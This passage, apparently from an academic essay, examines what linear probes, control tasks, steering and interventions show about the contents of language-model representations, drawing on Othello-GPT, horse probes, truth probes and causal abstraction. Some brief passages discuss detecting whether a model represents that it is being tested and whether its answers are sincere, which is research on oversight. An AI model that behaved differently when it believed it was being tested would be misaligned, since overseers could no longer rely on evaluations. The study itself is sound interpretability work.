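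Failed predictions can then count against a gloss. Suppose a state in a language model fires on prompts laid out like exam questions. The glosses "I am being tested" and "this looks like an exam" both fit. If the purpose is to predict how the model will behave with customers, researchers could try casually worded tests and real requests that look like exams. If the state fires on the real requests but not on the tests, "I am being tested" is a poor gloss for that purpose, because it leads researchers to expect the wrong behaviour.

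On Egan's view, validation would therefore involve checking what a state correlates with and what it causes, and then whether the gloss serves the stated purpose. There would be no further test of whether the gloss matched the state's real content. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, also consider usefulness when deciding whether a state is like a belief, but they combine it with the state's role in the model.

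Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, thinks deflationists draw too strong a conclusion from cases like the frog's. Scientists may be unable to specify exactly what an animal's neurons represent, but it doesn't follow that the content depends on the scientists' interests. An aneroid barometer can work as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on what it measures and where, but an altimeter in a cockpit is still an altimeter even if an observer is interested in tyres.

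In *Content is pragmatic*, Egan makes the same charge of hidden pragmatism against Shea's theory. Shea replies that relying on causal explanations makes content no more relative to interests than the properties in other sciences.

### Face cells and the defence of content

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, tries to answer Egan's challenge while accepting her two requirements for content to belong in the theory proper. First, scientists must distinguish states partly by their contents, so that a change in content would change what the system does or how it does it. Second, a natural relation must determine the content, rather than the scientists' wish to communicate clearly. He argues that Le Chang and Doris Tsao's 2017 study of face recognition in macaques satisfies both.

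Chang and Tsao marked landmarks by hand on photographs of 200 faces. From these photographs they derived 25 measures of shape, such as combinations of hairline, face width and eye height, and 25 measures of appearance, such as skin texture. They could model the response of a cell in a monkey's brain as a dot product between a face's 50 numbers and a list of 50 numbers describing the cell's preferences, which is the same operation as *w* · *h* in a linear probe. Some cells responded mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance. Chang and Tsao used recordings of these cells to reconstruct, with high accuracy, the faces the monkeys were seeing.

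Heemskerk argues that the scientists must have distinguished the two kinds of cell by content, since both compute a dot product. One could reply that the cells compute different functions because they multiply the input by different numbers. He answers that those numbers come only from the cells' observed responses to shape and appearance, and that without this connection the numbers would not explain how monkeys recognise faces.

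This answer is weaker for artificial networks, because researchers can read the weights directly and use them to distinguish two neurons without knowing what either responds to. The weights alone would not explain why a robot succeeds in finding horses, but Egan agrees that the explanation must include correlations with the environment. She and Heemskerk agree that scientists need to discover these external relations, but disagree about whether any of them amount to content.

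Heemskerk also proposes that a state can represent something only if the system can detect it in its input and later parts of the system can read it from the state. He imagines a neuron that fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, in a brain whose later neurons respond to any rate above 50 as if it were 50. A scientist could use the firing rate to distinguish the colours, but the brain could not. Similarly, a probe might separate horses from cows using a difference that a network's later layers do not use. Harding's use criterion also guards against mistaking such a difference for something the network represents.

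These limits exclude many contents, but probably not *horse or cow at night*, since a network that fires at both may process them the same way from then on. Heemskerk accepts some indeterminacy, as long as the content is precise enough to test. He also admits that Chang and Tsao mainly showed what they themselves could decode, and that their hypothesis about what the monkey's brain can decode needs further testing.

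He regards the claim that the cells represent faces as merely a gloss, because Chang and Tsao defined shape by exact measurements but never defined "face". By that strict standard of precision, many of the labels that interpretability researchers give to directions and features are glosses too. For "the model represents that it is being tested" to be more than a gloss, researchers would have to define a test precisely enough to vary its properties one at a time, and then show that later layers respond to those properties.

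## What each position demands of the same probing result

In an invented example, a team gives a language model 1,000 short passages, half about horses and half about cows, tractors or the weather. The team trains a linear probe on 800 of them, and the probe classifies 97% of the other 200 correctly. The team then steers the model by adding the probe's direction to its activations while it answers unrelated questions. The share of answers that mention horses rises from 1% to 60%, and the team concludes that the direction represents horses.

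*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) sorts claims about a feature into six levels by the evidence they need. The probe establishes the lowest level, that some decoder predicts the feature better with the activations than without them. The fifth level requires that changing the feature changes behaviour through the proposed pathway. The steering result supports part of this, since the behaviour changed, but nobody has traced the pathway. The highest level requires an account of the feature that predicts results researchers did not use in building it.

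But "animal that people ride" fits the passages as well as *horse* does, because none of them mentions a camel or a donkey. Steering may not separate the two labels either. If nineteen out of twenty ridden animals in the training text were horses, a model steered towards ridden animals would also produce text mostly about horses.

### What each would ask the team

An externalist who follows Putnam or Burge would ask what connects the model's states to horses. The team can answer that the model learned from people who use the word "horse" for horses, and that the team uses the word the same way. This doesn't rule out that the direction means *animal that people ride*, because those people also talk about camels. So the externalist also needs tests that show which passages activate the direction.

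Someone who bases content on function would ask why training kept the direction. The probe and the steering test concern only the finished model, so the team would also need the training data and copies of the model saved during training. Landau and Keren discuss Davidson's "Swampman", an exact copy of a person created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a similar case, a model whose random weights happen to match those of a trained one. Shea thinks that content could come later in such cases, through feedback. If so, the relevant history of a model that keeps learning after release includes its users' feedback, and the team would need records of that too.

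Even with complete records, function theorists could disagree about what counts as an error. Suppose a passage describes a camel in words that writers normally use only for horses, and the direction responds. Harding notes that theorists who follow Neander usually don't count a case as misrepresentation if the system worked properly and its surroundings were misleading. Other function theorists would count the response to the camel passage as a mistake.

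Someone who thinks a state's content depends on its internal role would treat the steered model's talk about horses as weak evidence, because a state that merely made the word "horse" more likely would also produce it. They would want the team to check whether the steered model infers that an animal has hooves or that its young is a foal, and whether the direction also responds to the French word "cheval". Chalmers describes research that shows why such checks matter. After researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but when given the words "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower".

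On the task-relative view, the team has not yet chosen a task. Mentioning horses in an answer about tax returns only makes the answer worse. Harding's ablation and correction tests would need a task such as answering questions about animal care. Egan would also ask what the label is for, since a vet needs to distinguish horses from camels, but a historian of transport might be satisfied with *animal that people ride*.

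The table separates facts that help determine content from facts that only help someone discover it. In the last column, "content" means content relative to the chosen task or purpose.

| Kind of fact | Environment and community | Function | Internal role | Task or purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which test passages are about horses | Evidence | Evidence | Evidence | Evidence |
| Who uses the model now, and where | May help determine content | Matters if the model is still learning | Evidence at most | Matters if the task involves it |
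| How training shaped the model | May help determine content | Helps determine content | Evidence at most | Evidence at most |
| What the direction does inside the model | Helps determine content | Helps determine content | Determines content | Helps determine content |
| The researcher's task or purpose | No effect on content | No effect on content | No effect on content | Helps determine content |

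People who hold any of the four positions can use the team's labels, but none of the positions implies that the labels give the direction its content. If the team lost the labels, the direction would still represent whatever it represented before.

### Does externalism require a new check each time?

An externalist might defend a strict rule of method like this:

1. What a state represents depends partly on facts outside the model.
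2. To be justified in claiming that a state represents something, a researcher needs grounds for believing that the relevant facts hold.
3. So she must check facts outside the model each time she decodes a state.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because she may already have the grounds she needs. A spring scale shows how hard gravity pulls on a bag of flour, and on the Moon it would show about a sixth as much. The amount of flour a reading indicates therefore depends on where the scale is. A cook doesn't measure gravity before baking, because she knows she is on Earth.

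Cappelen and Dever come closest to accepting the strict rule at the end of *Making AI Intelligible*, where they reject the search for content inside a system. Chalmers accepts that content may depend on the environment but draws a milder conclusion. He describes interpretation as working out a system's attitudes from its computational facts "plus relevant environmental facts", and he counts the system's history among the computational facts. An interpreter could establish many of these facts once for a whole model. For example, all the features in the autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet come from a model with one training history, so researchers who established which communities' English it had learned wouldn't need to do so again for each feature. They would need to reconsider if the model's circumstances changed, as when the wildlife agency's copy went to Sweden.

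The strict rule is more plausible if content depends on function. Training may have kept one direction because it helped the model recognise horses and another because it helped with rhyme, so researchers need evidence about the history of each direction, not just one general fact about the training text. Two externalists could therefore reasonably disagree about how many checks the team needs if one thinks content comes from a shared language and the other thinks it comes from selection.

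### Does internalism make external facts unnecessary?

The opposite argument begins with the claim that a state's role inside the model determines its content. Because researchers can inspect every weight and activation, they might seem to need no facts from outside the model. Piantadosi and Hill's account of meaning comes close to this conclusion.

Harding gives a reason to resist it. If researchers could read properties such as part of speech directly off the activations, they would have little need for probes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call it a paradox that researchers have complete formal knowledge of a network and still don't understand it.

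Suppose the team finds that direction 412 strengthens direction 77 and weakens direction 903. The three directions might stand for *horse*, *hoof* and *engine*, or for *violin*, *bow* and *drum*. An internalist could reply that thousands of such relations would eventually rule out violins, but someone would still have to compare the relations with what people know about horses and violins. In practice, the easiest way to learn what direction 412 does is to show the model passages about known subjects. The labels on those passages are evidence about the direction's role, but not part of it.

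Researchers need to know how English speakers use the word "horse" to recognise a steered model's output as talk about horses, even though steering seems to avoid labels because the model produces the word itself. A researcher who couldn't read English would see only that some tokens had become more common. Everyone on the team already knows how the word is used, so they may not notice that they are relying on an external fact.

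Methods that train without labels also rely on assumptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that using a sparse autoencoder means assuming that features lie along directions and that only a few are active at once. This is a weaker objection to internalism, because these assumptions are about how networks store information, and someone could test them without knowing anything about horses.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as explaining a network in isolation through its internal causes, which they contrast with explaining it by its purpose. They also hold that a representation corresponds to features of the input and "hence the external world". These claims are compatible if internal causes explain how the direction works, while facts about the input help to show that it represents horses. A function theorist's explanation of why it represents horses would then fall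 outside mechanistic interpretability as they define it.

External labels can also mislead an internalist. Goedecke, in *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, explains that he can't read German well enough to recognise verbs. A mind-reader who knew German could still combine his brain's responses to different strings of letters into a pattern that occurred whenever he saw a verb. Only the mind-reader would know which words were verbs. Goedecke therefore recommends trusting a pattern only if strengthening or weakening it observably changes behaviour. The team's direction passes this test, so the steering result is better evidence than the probe's 97% alone. But passing doesn't show whether the direction represents *horse* or *animal that people ride*.

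### Whether tests can single out one content

The four positions also differ on what experiments can establish. One disagreement is whether controls and interventions can narrow a state's possible contents to one.

The team could add passages about camels and donkeys. If the direction doesn't respond to them, it probably doesn't represent ridden animals in general. It might still represent *horse or zebra*, so the team could test zebras next. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* calls the hypotheses that remain an "equivalence class", because researchers can't tell them apart by anything they do with the model. The paper compares them to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same and can't be told apart without a magnet.

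*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends reporting the whole class of explanations when the evidence doesn't support a unique one. It also shows that if at least one explanation fits every test case perfectly, dropping cases can't reduce the number of perfect explanations.

Suppose the labels *horse* and *horse or zebra* both passed every test on the finished model. An internalist could conclude that nothing makes one label more correct than the other. A function theorist would look for training records that might favour one, as in the example of the farmer's alarm. On the task-relative view, the team could choose whichever label suited its purpose. These differences matter less if good controls rule out every alternative a user would care about.

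Experiments can show how often this happens, though this may be harder to do in larger models. Landau and Keren report a 2026 proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of chance correlations between activations and properties of interest grows with model size. When Gröger's group controlled for this growth, much of the similarity that others had reported between different models disappeared.

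### Whether labels about the world identify beliefs

Facts about the world also may not show what a model believes. Suppose the team writes 100 statements about horses and labels them true or false, but the model has the wrong belief about ten of them. A probe that perfectly followed the model's beliefs would score 90%. Another probe might score 100% by using information that the activations carry but the model doesn't use. Choosing the probe with the higher score would then mean choosing the worse one for detecting beliefs.

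A function theorist has some reason to expect true-or-false labels to lead researchers to the right state if they think preference tuning selects states for tracking facts. Someone who emphasises internal role would look for the state that guides the model's answers and actions, even when that state is mistaken. Williams and colleagues describe an argument for this second approach by Levinstein and Herrmann, who hold that a state that carries information counts as a belief only if the system uses it appropriately.

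Chalmers suggests that a model probably has a false belief if it consistently gives the same wrong answer. This would let researchers label beliefs without assuming they are true. But this approach depends on the model's answers being sincere, which developers can't assume. Cases where the model is wrong are therefore the most informative for comparing these approaches.

### Whether a decoder can check itself

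The remaining disagreement concerns natural language autoencoders, in which one model describes an activation in words and a second tests the description by trying to rebuild the activation from it. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that accurate rebuilding shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation. The description could still be false if, for example, both models learned to use "a horse in a field" for an activation that represents a camel.

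They think a check should be independent of the explanation it tests. They judge other checks against an experiment in which researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers replaced a feature they had labelled "Texas" with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If the labels had been wrong, the swap probably would not have changed the answer to "Sacramento".

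Internalists have more reason than externalists to hope that a decoder can be checked without facts from outside the model, because they think everything that determines content is inside it. An externalist would point out that a natural language autoencoder would describe and rebuild the "elk" activation identically in Alberta and Sweden. But Šekrst and Geld's objection doesn't depend on externalism. Even if the model's internal states completely determine content, a false description can still lead to an accurate reconstruction. To find out how common this is, researchers need to test how well false descriptions rebuild the activation, using cases where they can independently establish whether a description is true.

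## How far controls and interventions can establish what a probe has found

The horse probe in the last section classified 97% of new passages correctly, but it could have done so without finding a representation of horses. Activations usually preserve information about which words a model has read. A probe with enough capacity could memorise that "saddle", "mane" and "foal" go with the label 1. In that case, the network would have contributed little more than a copy of its input.

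Brain researchers have had the same argument. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2019), in *Decoding the Brain*, named an assumption behind many scanning studies the "decoder's dictum". According to the dictum, if a classifier can decode information from a pattern of brain activity, that is strong evidence that the pattern represents the information. They reject it because the brain may not use the information a classifier decodes, just as a model may not use what a probe finds. They put more trust in decoding that also predicts behaviour. For example, if people are slowest to sort the pictures that are hardest for the classifier, the brain probably relies on something like what the classifier found.

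### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes testing how much a probe can memorise by giving it a second, meaningless task. In the main experiment, the real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. The control task used a random label for each word in the vocabulary and kept that label the same in every sentence. No rule connects the words with these labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

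They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. Some probes were linear, and others were small neural networks with a hidden layer.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate at the real task. But the largest could also learn an arbitrary label for nearly every word, so its 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make it easier to tell which word is which.

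A control task helps separate what the network has computed from what the probe has memorised, but it can't help us choose between two labels that fit the same examples, such as "horse" and "animal that people ride" in the horse team's passages, because probes for the two labels would be equally selective.

### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. Like Harding later, they treated probing as a way to estimate mutual information, so a weaker probe gives a worse estimate. They also saw no reason to penalise memorisation, since learning a language involves memorising many words.

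Their argument has an awkward consequence for probing in general:

1. A network computes its activations from the sentence alone, so the activations can't carry more information about parts of speech than the sentence does.
2. Two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same activations, so someone could in principle recover the sentence from them. The activations therefore can't carry less information than the sentence.
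3. So the activations and the sentence carry the same amount of information about parts of speech, or about anything else.

Researchers would therefore learn about English from a perfect probe, but nothing about the network. This is also a problem for the simplest informational theories of content. If representing something were just carrying information about it, the activations for a sentence would represent everything the sentence carries information about, however little the network had done with it.

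Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, a method that gives each word the same list of numbers in every context. In English, a probe on BERT's activations reduced the uncertainty about a word's part of speech from 3.61 bits to 0.23, and a probe on the fastText numbers reduced it to 0.39. BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages they tested. They concluded that researchers should study how easily a probe can extract information, but admitted that nobody had a good definition of ease.

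*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed measuring how many bits it takes to send the correct labels to someone who already has the activations. The total includes the effort of learning the probe. A long memorised list takes many bits to send, so this measure penalises memorisation without a separate control task.

Control tasks also have a flaw. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. This made it the least selective probe in the study by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The measure relies on the assumption that success on a control task must come from the probe. But the task gives each word a fixed random label, so activations that preserve word identity also make the task easier.

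### Probe design in 2026

Researchers still disagree about simple versus complex probes, but they agree more about how to report results. Barez and colleagues recommend using the simplest probe that works, including a control task, repeating runs, and intervening on the network to test whether it uses what the probe found. They regard probing mainly as a source of hypotheses.

Researchers now often design controls to test for a specific shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would produce the right answer when inserted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only an activation's position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among activations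 at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

A control can add errors of its own. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) used a probe to try to detect whether a model had seen test questions in training. A probe can separate old questions from new ones by topic or style, even if the model has seen neither, so Braun estimated how much of the probe's success came from such surface differences and subtracted it. But the estimate varied a lot between runs. Allowing for this variation raised the *p*-value of the only significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Choosing the correction also required knowing how the two sets of questions differed as texts, which nobody could have learned from the activations alone.

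Some researchers avoid labels altogether. In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) tested how well decoders could rebuild a layer's input from its output in image networks. They compared trained layers with randomly initialised ones. In 18 of 20 cases, the simplest and the most powerful decoder gave the same result for whether the trained or the random layer preserved more of the input. So the choice of decoder may matter less when researchers only want to compare networks. However, the experiment measures how much of the input survives, not what the surviving information represents.

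There is also a theoretical argument for simple probes. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) consider two language models that give identical outputs. Their final-layer activations may look different, but under standard assumptions one set is a stretched, rotated or shifted version of the other. They think a family of probes should not depend on such differences, and they prove that the only families of limited capacity that meet this condition are polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes have degree 1, and probes of degree 2 can also multiply pairs of numbers from the activation.

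According to this result, any such probe for one model has a counterpart for the other, and the two probes give the same score for each input. If the two models differ in content only because of their training histories, as Coelho Mollo and Millière think is possible, these probes could not reveal the difference.

### Othello-GPT

Othello has been a popular test case because anyone can replay a list of moves and see what is on the board. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a grid of 64 tiles. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

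In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the network that Coelho Mollo and Millière use as their main example. It learned from 20 million random legal games, written as lists of moves, and never received the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To test whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves. That copy's top prediction was illegal 0.02% of the time.

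They then trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer, and did only a little better than linear probes on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%, but on the untrained network they were wrong about 26% of the time. This makes it unlikely that the larger probes had computed the board by themselves.

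To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues chose a tile and adjusted the activations until the probe's output for that tile changed to a different colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If the board allowed eight legal moves, for instance, they took the network's top eight predictions and counted both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. The network averaged 0.12 errors with the adjustment and 2.68 without it. On boards that no legal game can reach, where the network could not have memorised the moves, the adjustment reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

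### Black and white, or mine and yours

Linear probes had failed because of the labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, which raised the best accuracy of a linear probe from 75.0% to 99.6%. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reported nearly the same result and pointed out that the rules for legal moves depend only on which discs are the player's own.

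A little algebra shows why a linear probe can read one set of labels and not the other. Let *m* be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let *t* be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when *m* and *t* have the same sign. Suppose the activation contains *m* and *t*, and a linear probe computes *am* + *bt* + *c*, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. It would need to satisfy four conditions:

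- *a* + *b* + *c* > 0 (mine, black to move)
- −*a* − *b* + *c* > 0 (yours, white to move)
- *a* − *b* + *c* < 0 (mine, white to move)
- −*a* + *b* + *c* < 0 (yours, black to move)

Adding the first two inequalities gives *c* > 0, and adding the last two gives *c* < 0, so no linear probe can do it. About 53% of tiles in Li and colleagues' data were empty. A linear probe that recognised every empty tile and guessed the colours of the others would therefore score about 76%, close to what Nanda and colleagues found.

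Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between labels for a disc's colour and labels for its owner. On any given turn, changing a disc from black to white also changes its owner, which is why Li and colleagues' interventions worked even though their labels didn't match the way the network seems to store the board. A successful edit was good evidence that the network represented the disc, but not that it represented the disc's colour rather than its owner.

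Other internal evidence does favour "mine". Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner by adding a single vector to the activation at each layer, with an average of 0.10 errors. A vector for "mine" should make a disc black on black's turn and white on white's turn, whereas a vector for "black" should make it black on both. They also found attention heads, the separate units of an attention module, that attended only to every other move, and so to one player's moves. This is encouraging for internalists, because tests on the network helped to choose between two contents that are equivalent for anyone looking at the board.

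The choice between "mine" and "black" as the label still depends partly on an assumption about how networks store information. One of Lee and Kondor's degree-2 probes could multiply *m* (whether a piece is "mine") by *t* (whose turn it is), and would then read "black" as accurately as "mine". The alternating attention heads are better evidence for "mine" than the linear probe's score, because they are part of how the network computes the board. Someone also had to think of the label "mine" before anyone could test it. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network, since black and white seem the natural categories to a person watching a game.

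The board doesn't explain everything the network does. Late in a game, the network often identifies the legal moves at a layer before the one where probes can read the whole board. Editing the board still changes the network's predictions this late in the game, so Nanda and colleagues suspect that it uses more than one method.

In a later study, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on the game. They recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy using a method that didn't need labelled examples, and found that the models had learned similar features. This makes it less likely that the original result depended on one network or on the labels used to train its probes. Yuan and Søgaard still needed to know the real layout to calculate the accuracy.

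None of these experiments could show which side of the board column A is on. If a club lettered its columns from right to left, a list of its moves would describe a mirror image of the usual game, but the network would compute the same activations and legal moves. Only the convention used by the people who record the games determines whether "A1" is on the left or the right.

### Interventions that succeed or fail for the wrong reason

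A common test of whether a network uses a probe's direction *w* is to remove that direction from an activation *h*:

*h*′ = *h* − ((*h* · *w*) / (*w* · *w*)) *w*

If *h* is (3, 1) and *w* is (1, 1), then *h* · *w* is 4 and *w* · *w* is 2. The researcher subtracts (4/2)*w*, or (2, 2), from *h* and gets (1, −1), which has no component along *w*. As with Harding's ablations, a worse output suggests that the network used the information. If the output is just as good, the network may have had another copy of it.

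Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, found a case like this in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The model had to continue sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Some features in a sparse autoencoder responded very strongly to one name. Removing such a feature reduced the model's preference for the right name by about 0.7, compared with an average preference of 3.73. But after Munigety removed fifteen of them at once, the model still preferred the right name in 98% of prompts. Features that were more selective for a name also tended to affect the output less (a correlation of −0.56). These results come from one small model and one task, but they are a good reason not to choose features by selectivity alone.

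An intervention can also succeed when the network doesn't normally use the direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen. In an invented example, each activation has three numbers, and later layers compute the score for "horse" by adding the second and third:

- The first number is 2 for horses and 0 for cows, but later layers ignore it.
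- The second number is 0 for every ordinary input.
- The third number is 1 for horses and 0 for cows.

A horse gives (2, 0, 1), with a score of 1, and a cow gives (0, 0, 0), with a score of 0. A researcher tests the direction (1, 1, 0) by replacing the cow's component along it with the horse's. The cow's activation becomes (1, 1, 0), and its score rises to 1 because the edit gives the second number a value it never normally has. The network normally uses only the third number to recognise horses, and the edit leaves that number unchanged. The researcher could therefore wrongly conclude that the direction carries the information the network uses to recognise horses.

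Replacing only the first number, or only the second, would have left the score at 0, giving a researcher who tried it good reason to suspect the direction. Makelov and colleagues think this kind of intervention can still be useful despite such illusions, but that a successful edit needs further support. The illusion is about the vehicle, since "horse" may be the right content for the third number even though the researcher has attached it to the wrong direction.

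### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers also use interventions to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm, an approach known as causal abstraction. They choose a map from the network's activations to the values of the algorithm's variables. They then change a variable in the algorithm, make the corresponding change to the activations, and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's does.

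Most studies use linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under reasonable assumptions, every network matches every algorithm if any map is allowed. Roughly, if each input produces a different activation, a complicated enough map can identify the input from the activation, run the algorithm itself, and pick a replacement activation that makes the network give the required output. Barez and colleagues note that even a network with random weights can pass such a test.

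Limiting researchers to linear maps blocks this trick, but the limit is justified only if networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow without that limit. Researchers had the same dispute over simple and complex probes, and adding interventions hasn't settled it.

### Networks with a known algorithm

If researchers already know how a network works, they can check whether their methods find the right answer. *Tracr* (2023) makes this possible with a compiler that turns a program into the weights of a transformer. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, collected 121 such programs with their compiled networks. GPT-4-turbo got only 57 of 101 programs right, so people had to write the rest.

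Compiled networks are tidier than trained ones, so a method that works on them may fail on an ordinary model. To address this, *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 networks trained to follow known algorithms. Most of them have more attention heads than the compiled versions, so some heads may play no part in the algorithm. A good method should leave those heads out of its explanation.

The ground truth in these tests comes from outside the finished network, because the researchers have the program that produced it. That program specifies the computation but not what the symbols stand for. Suppose a compiled network computes what fraction of the symbols so far have been "x". A factory might use "x" for a defective part, while a polling station might use it for a spoiled ballot. A method could identify every step of the program correctly without giving any evidence about which of these "x" stands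 for.

### The world and the data

Many experiments compare activations with facts about the world, although the network has received only data about it. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define a world model in a way that keeps the two apart. Their definition has four parts:

- *W* is the world, and α is the process that turns it into data. For a network that reads product reviews, α includes people writing them.
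- *f*₁ is the part of the network that turns the data into activations.
- *g* is a probe that reads a value from the activations.
- φ is a function that gives the correct value directly from the world.

The activations contain a world model if *g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*), at least approximately, for every state *w* of the world. This means that observing the world (α), running the network on that observation (*f*₁) and applying the probe (*g*) must give the same answer as computing φ directly from *w*. Both *g* and φ have to be simple, because otherwise almost any activations would qualify.

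They add a condition for calling the model "learned", which is that no equally simple probe could get the same answer straight from the data. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes on a language model's activations at the names of places, and could predict the places' latitude and longitude. They obtained similar results for the dates of historical figures and events. These results alone don't establish that the model had worked out a map of the world from its reading, because an equally simple probe might get the same answers straight from the data.

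Simple counts of which words occur together contain a rough map of where cities are. Suppose that, per thousand mentions, the word "snow" appears near "Helsinki" 30 times, near "Rome" 21 times and near "Nairobi" not at all. Doubling these invented counts gives 60, 42 and 0, each within two degrees of the city's real latitude. A linear probe could recover latitude from a network that merely passed the counts along. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore think it would take more work to show that a language model had *learned* its map. A researcher could start by training the same kind of probe on the word counts and seeing how much worse it does than the probe trained on the model.

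Othello-GPT does better by this standard for the colours of occupied tiles, but not for which tiles are empty. A linear function of the list of moves can already show which tiles are empty, because a tile stays occupied once someone has played there, so the network's record of empty tiles isn't learned in this sense. No linear function of the moves can keep track of the colours, because they depend on every capture during the game.

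Two more conditions concern the network's output. A world model is "emergent" if no simple function could read it from the output. This condition excludes a network whose whole task is to report the property in question. A world model is "causal" if its value helps determine some aspect of the output. The board edits are good evidence that Othello-GPT's model is causal.

All these tests require a researcher to choose φ and calculate its values, so she needs facts about the world. The definition also allows more than one choice of φ. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give the example of a neuron in a network that other researchers had trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. The neuron's activity matched people's judgements of whether a review was positive. When those researchers fixed it at a high value, the network wrote positive text, and at a low value it wrote negative text. Li,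 Viégas and Wattenberg treat the neuron as a model of the writer's state of mind. But people had judged the writer's mood by reading the review and the effect of the intervention by reading the network's text, so the results fit "this text sounds pleased" as well as "the writer is pleased".

### Rival contents that agree on every input

A researcher could distinguish between the two readings of the neuron by giving the network a review in which the writer praises a blender warmly and then admits that the manufacturer paid for the praise. If the neuron's activation stays high after the admission, the neuron probably responds to tone, but if the activation drops, the neuron may respond to what the whole text suggests about the writer's feelings. New inputs like this can rule out many rival contents, as passages about camels could for the horse probe, and the researcher needs only ordinary knowledge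 to design them.

If the neuron's activation drops, a narrower disagreement remains over whether its content is *the writer is pleased* or *the text suggests that the writer is pleased*. Suppose two reviews are identical, but one is from a happy customer and the other is from someone who was not pleased and was secretly paid by the manufacturer. The network receives the same characters and computes the same activations for both. On the first reading, the neuron is wrong about the paid reviewer, while on the second it is right about both reviews. No probe, control task or intervention can distinguish these readings, because they predict the same activations and the same output for every possible text.

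The sceptic who thinks Othello-GPT represents only a complicated property of the list of moves is drawing a similar distinction, between the moves and the board. The difference matters little in practice for Othello, because the moves completely determine the board, so a state that is right about one is right about the other. But a review doesn't determine its writer's feelings, and a prompt doesn't determine whether someone is testing the model. A state could therefore represent the prompt reliably and still often be wrong about the situation.

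Internal checks also cannot distinguish *wapiti* from *moose* in the two wildlife offices, or the mistaken horse detector from the farmer's working alarm, because the weights are the same in each pair.

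## Truth in the world and belief in the model

In those examples, facts from outside the network would show which animal, training history or reviewer a researcher was dealing with. But when she wants to know what a model believes, facts about the world can also mislead her. Researchers look for beliefs with truth probes, which they train to separate the activations for true statements from those for false ones. They label the statements from the facts, but they usually hope to learn what the model takes to be true. The labels and the model's beliefs differ wherever the model is wrong, as in the example of the 100 statements about horses.

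### When the model is wrong about bats

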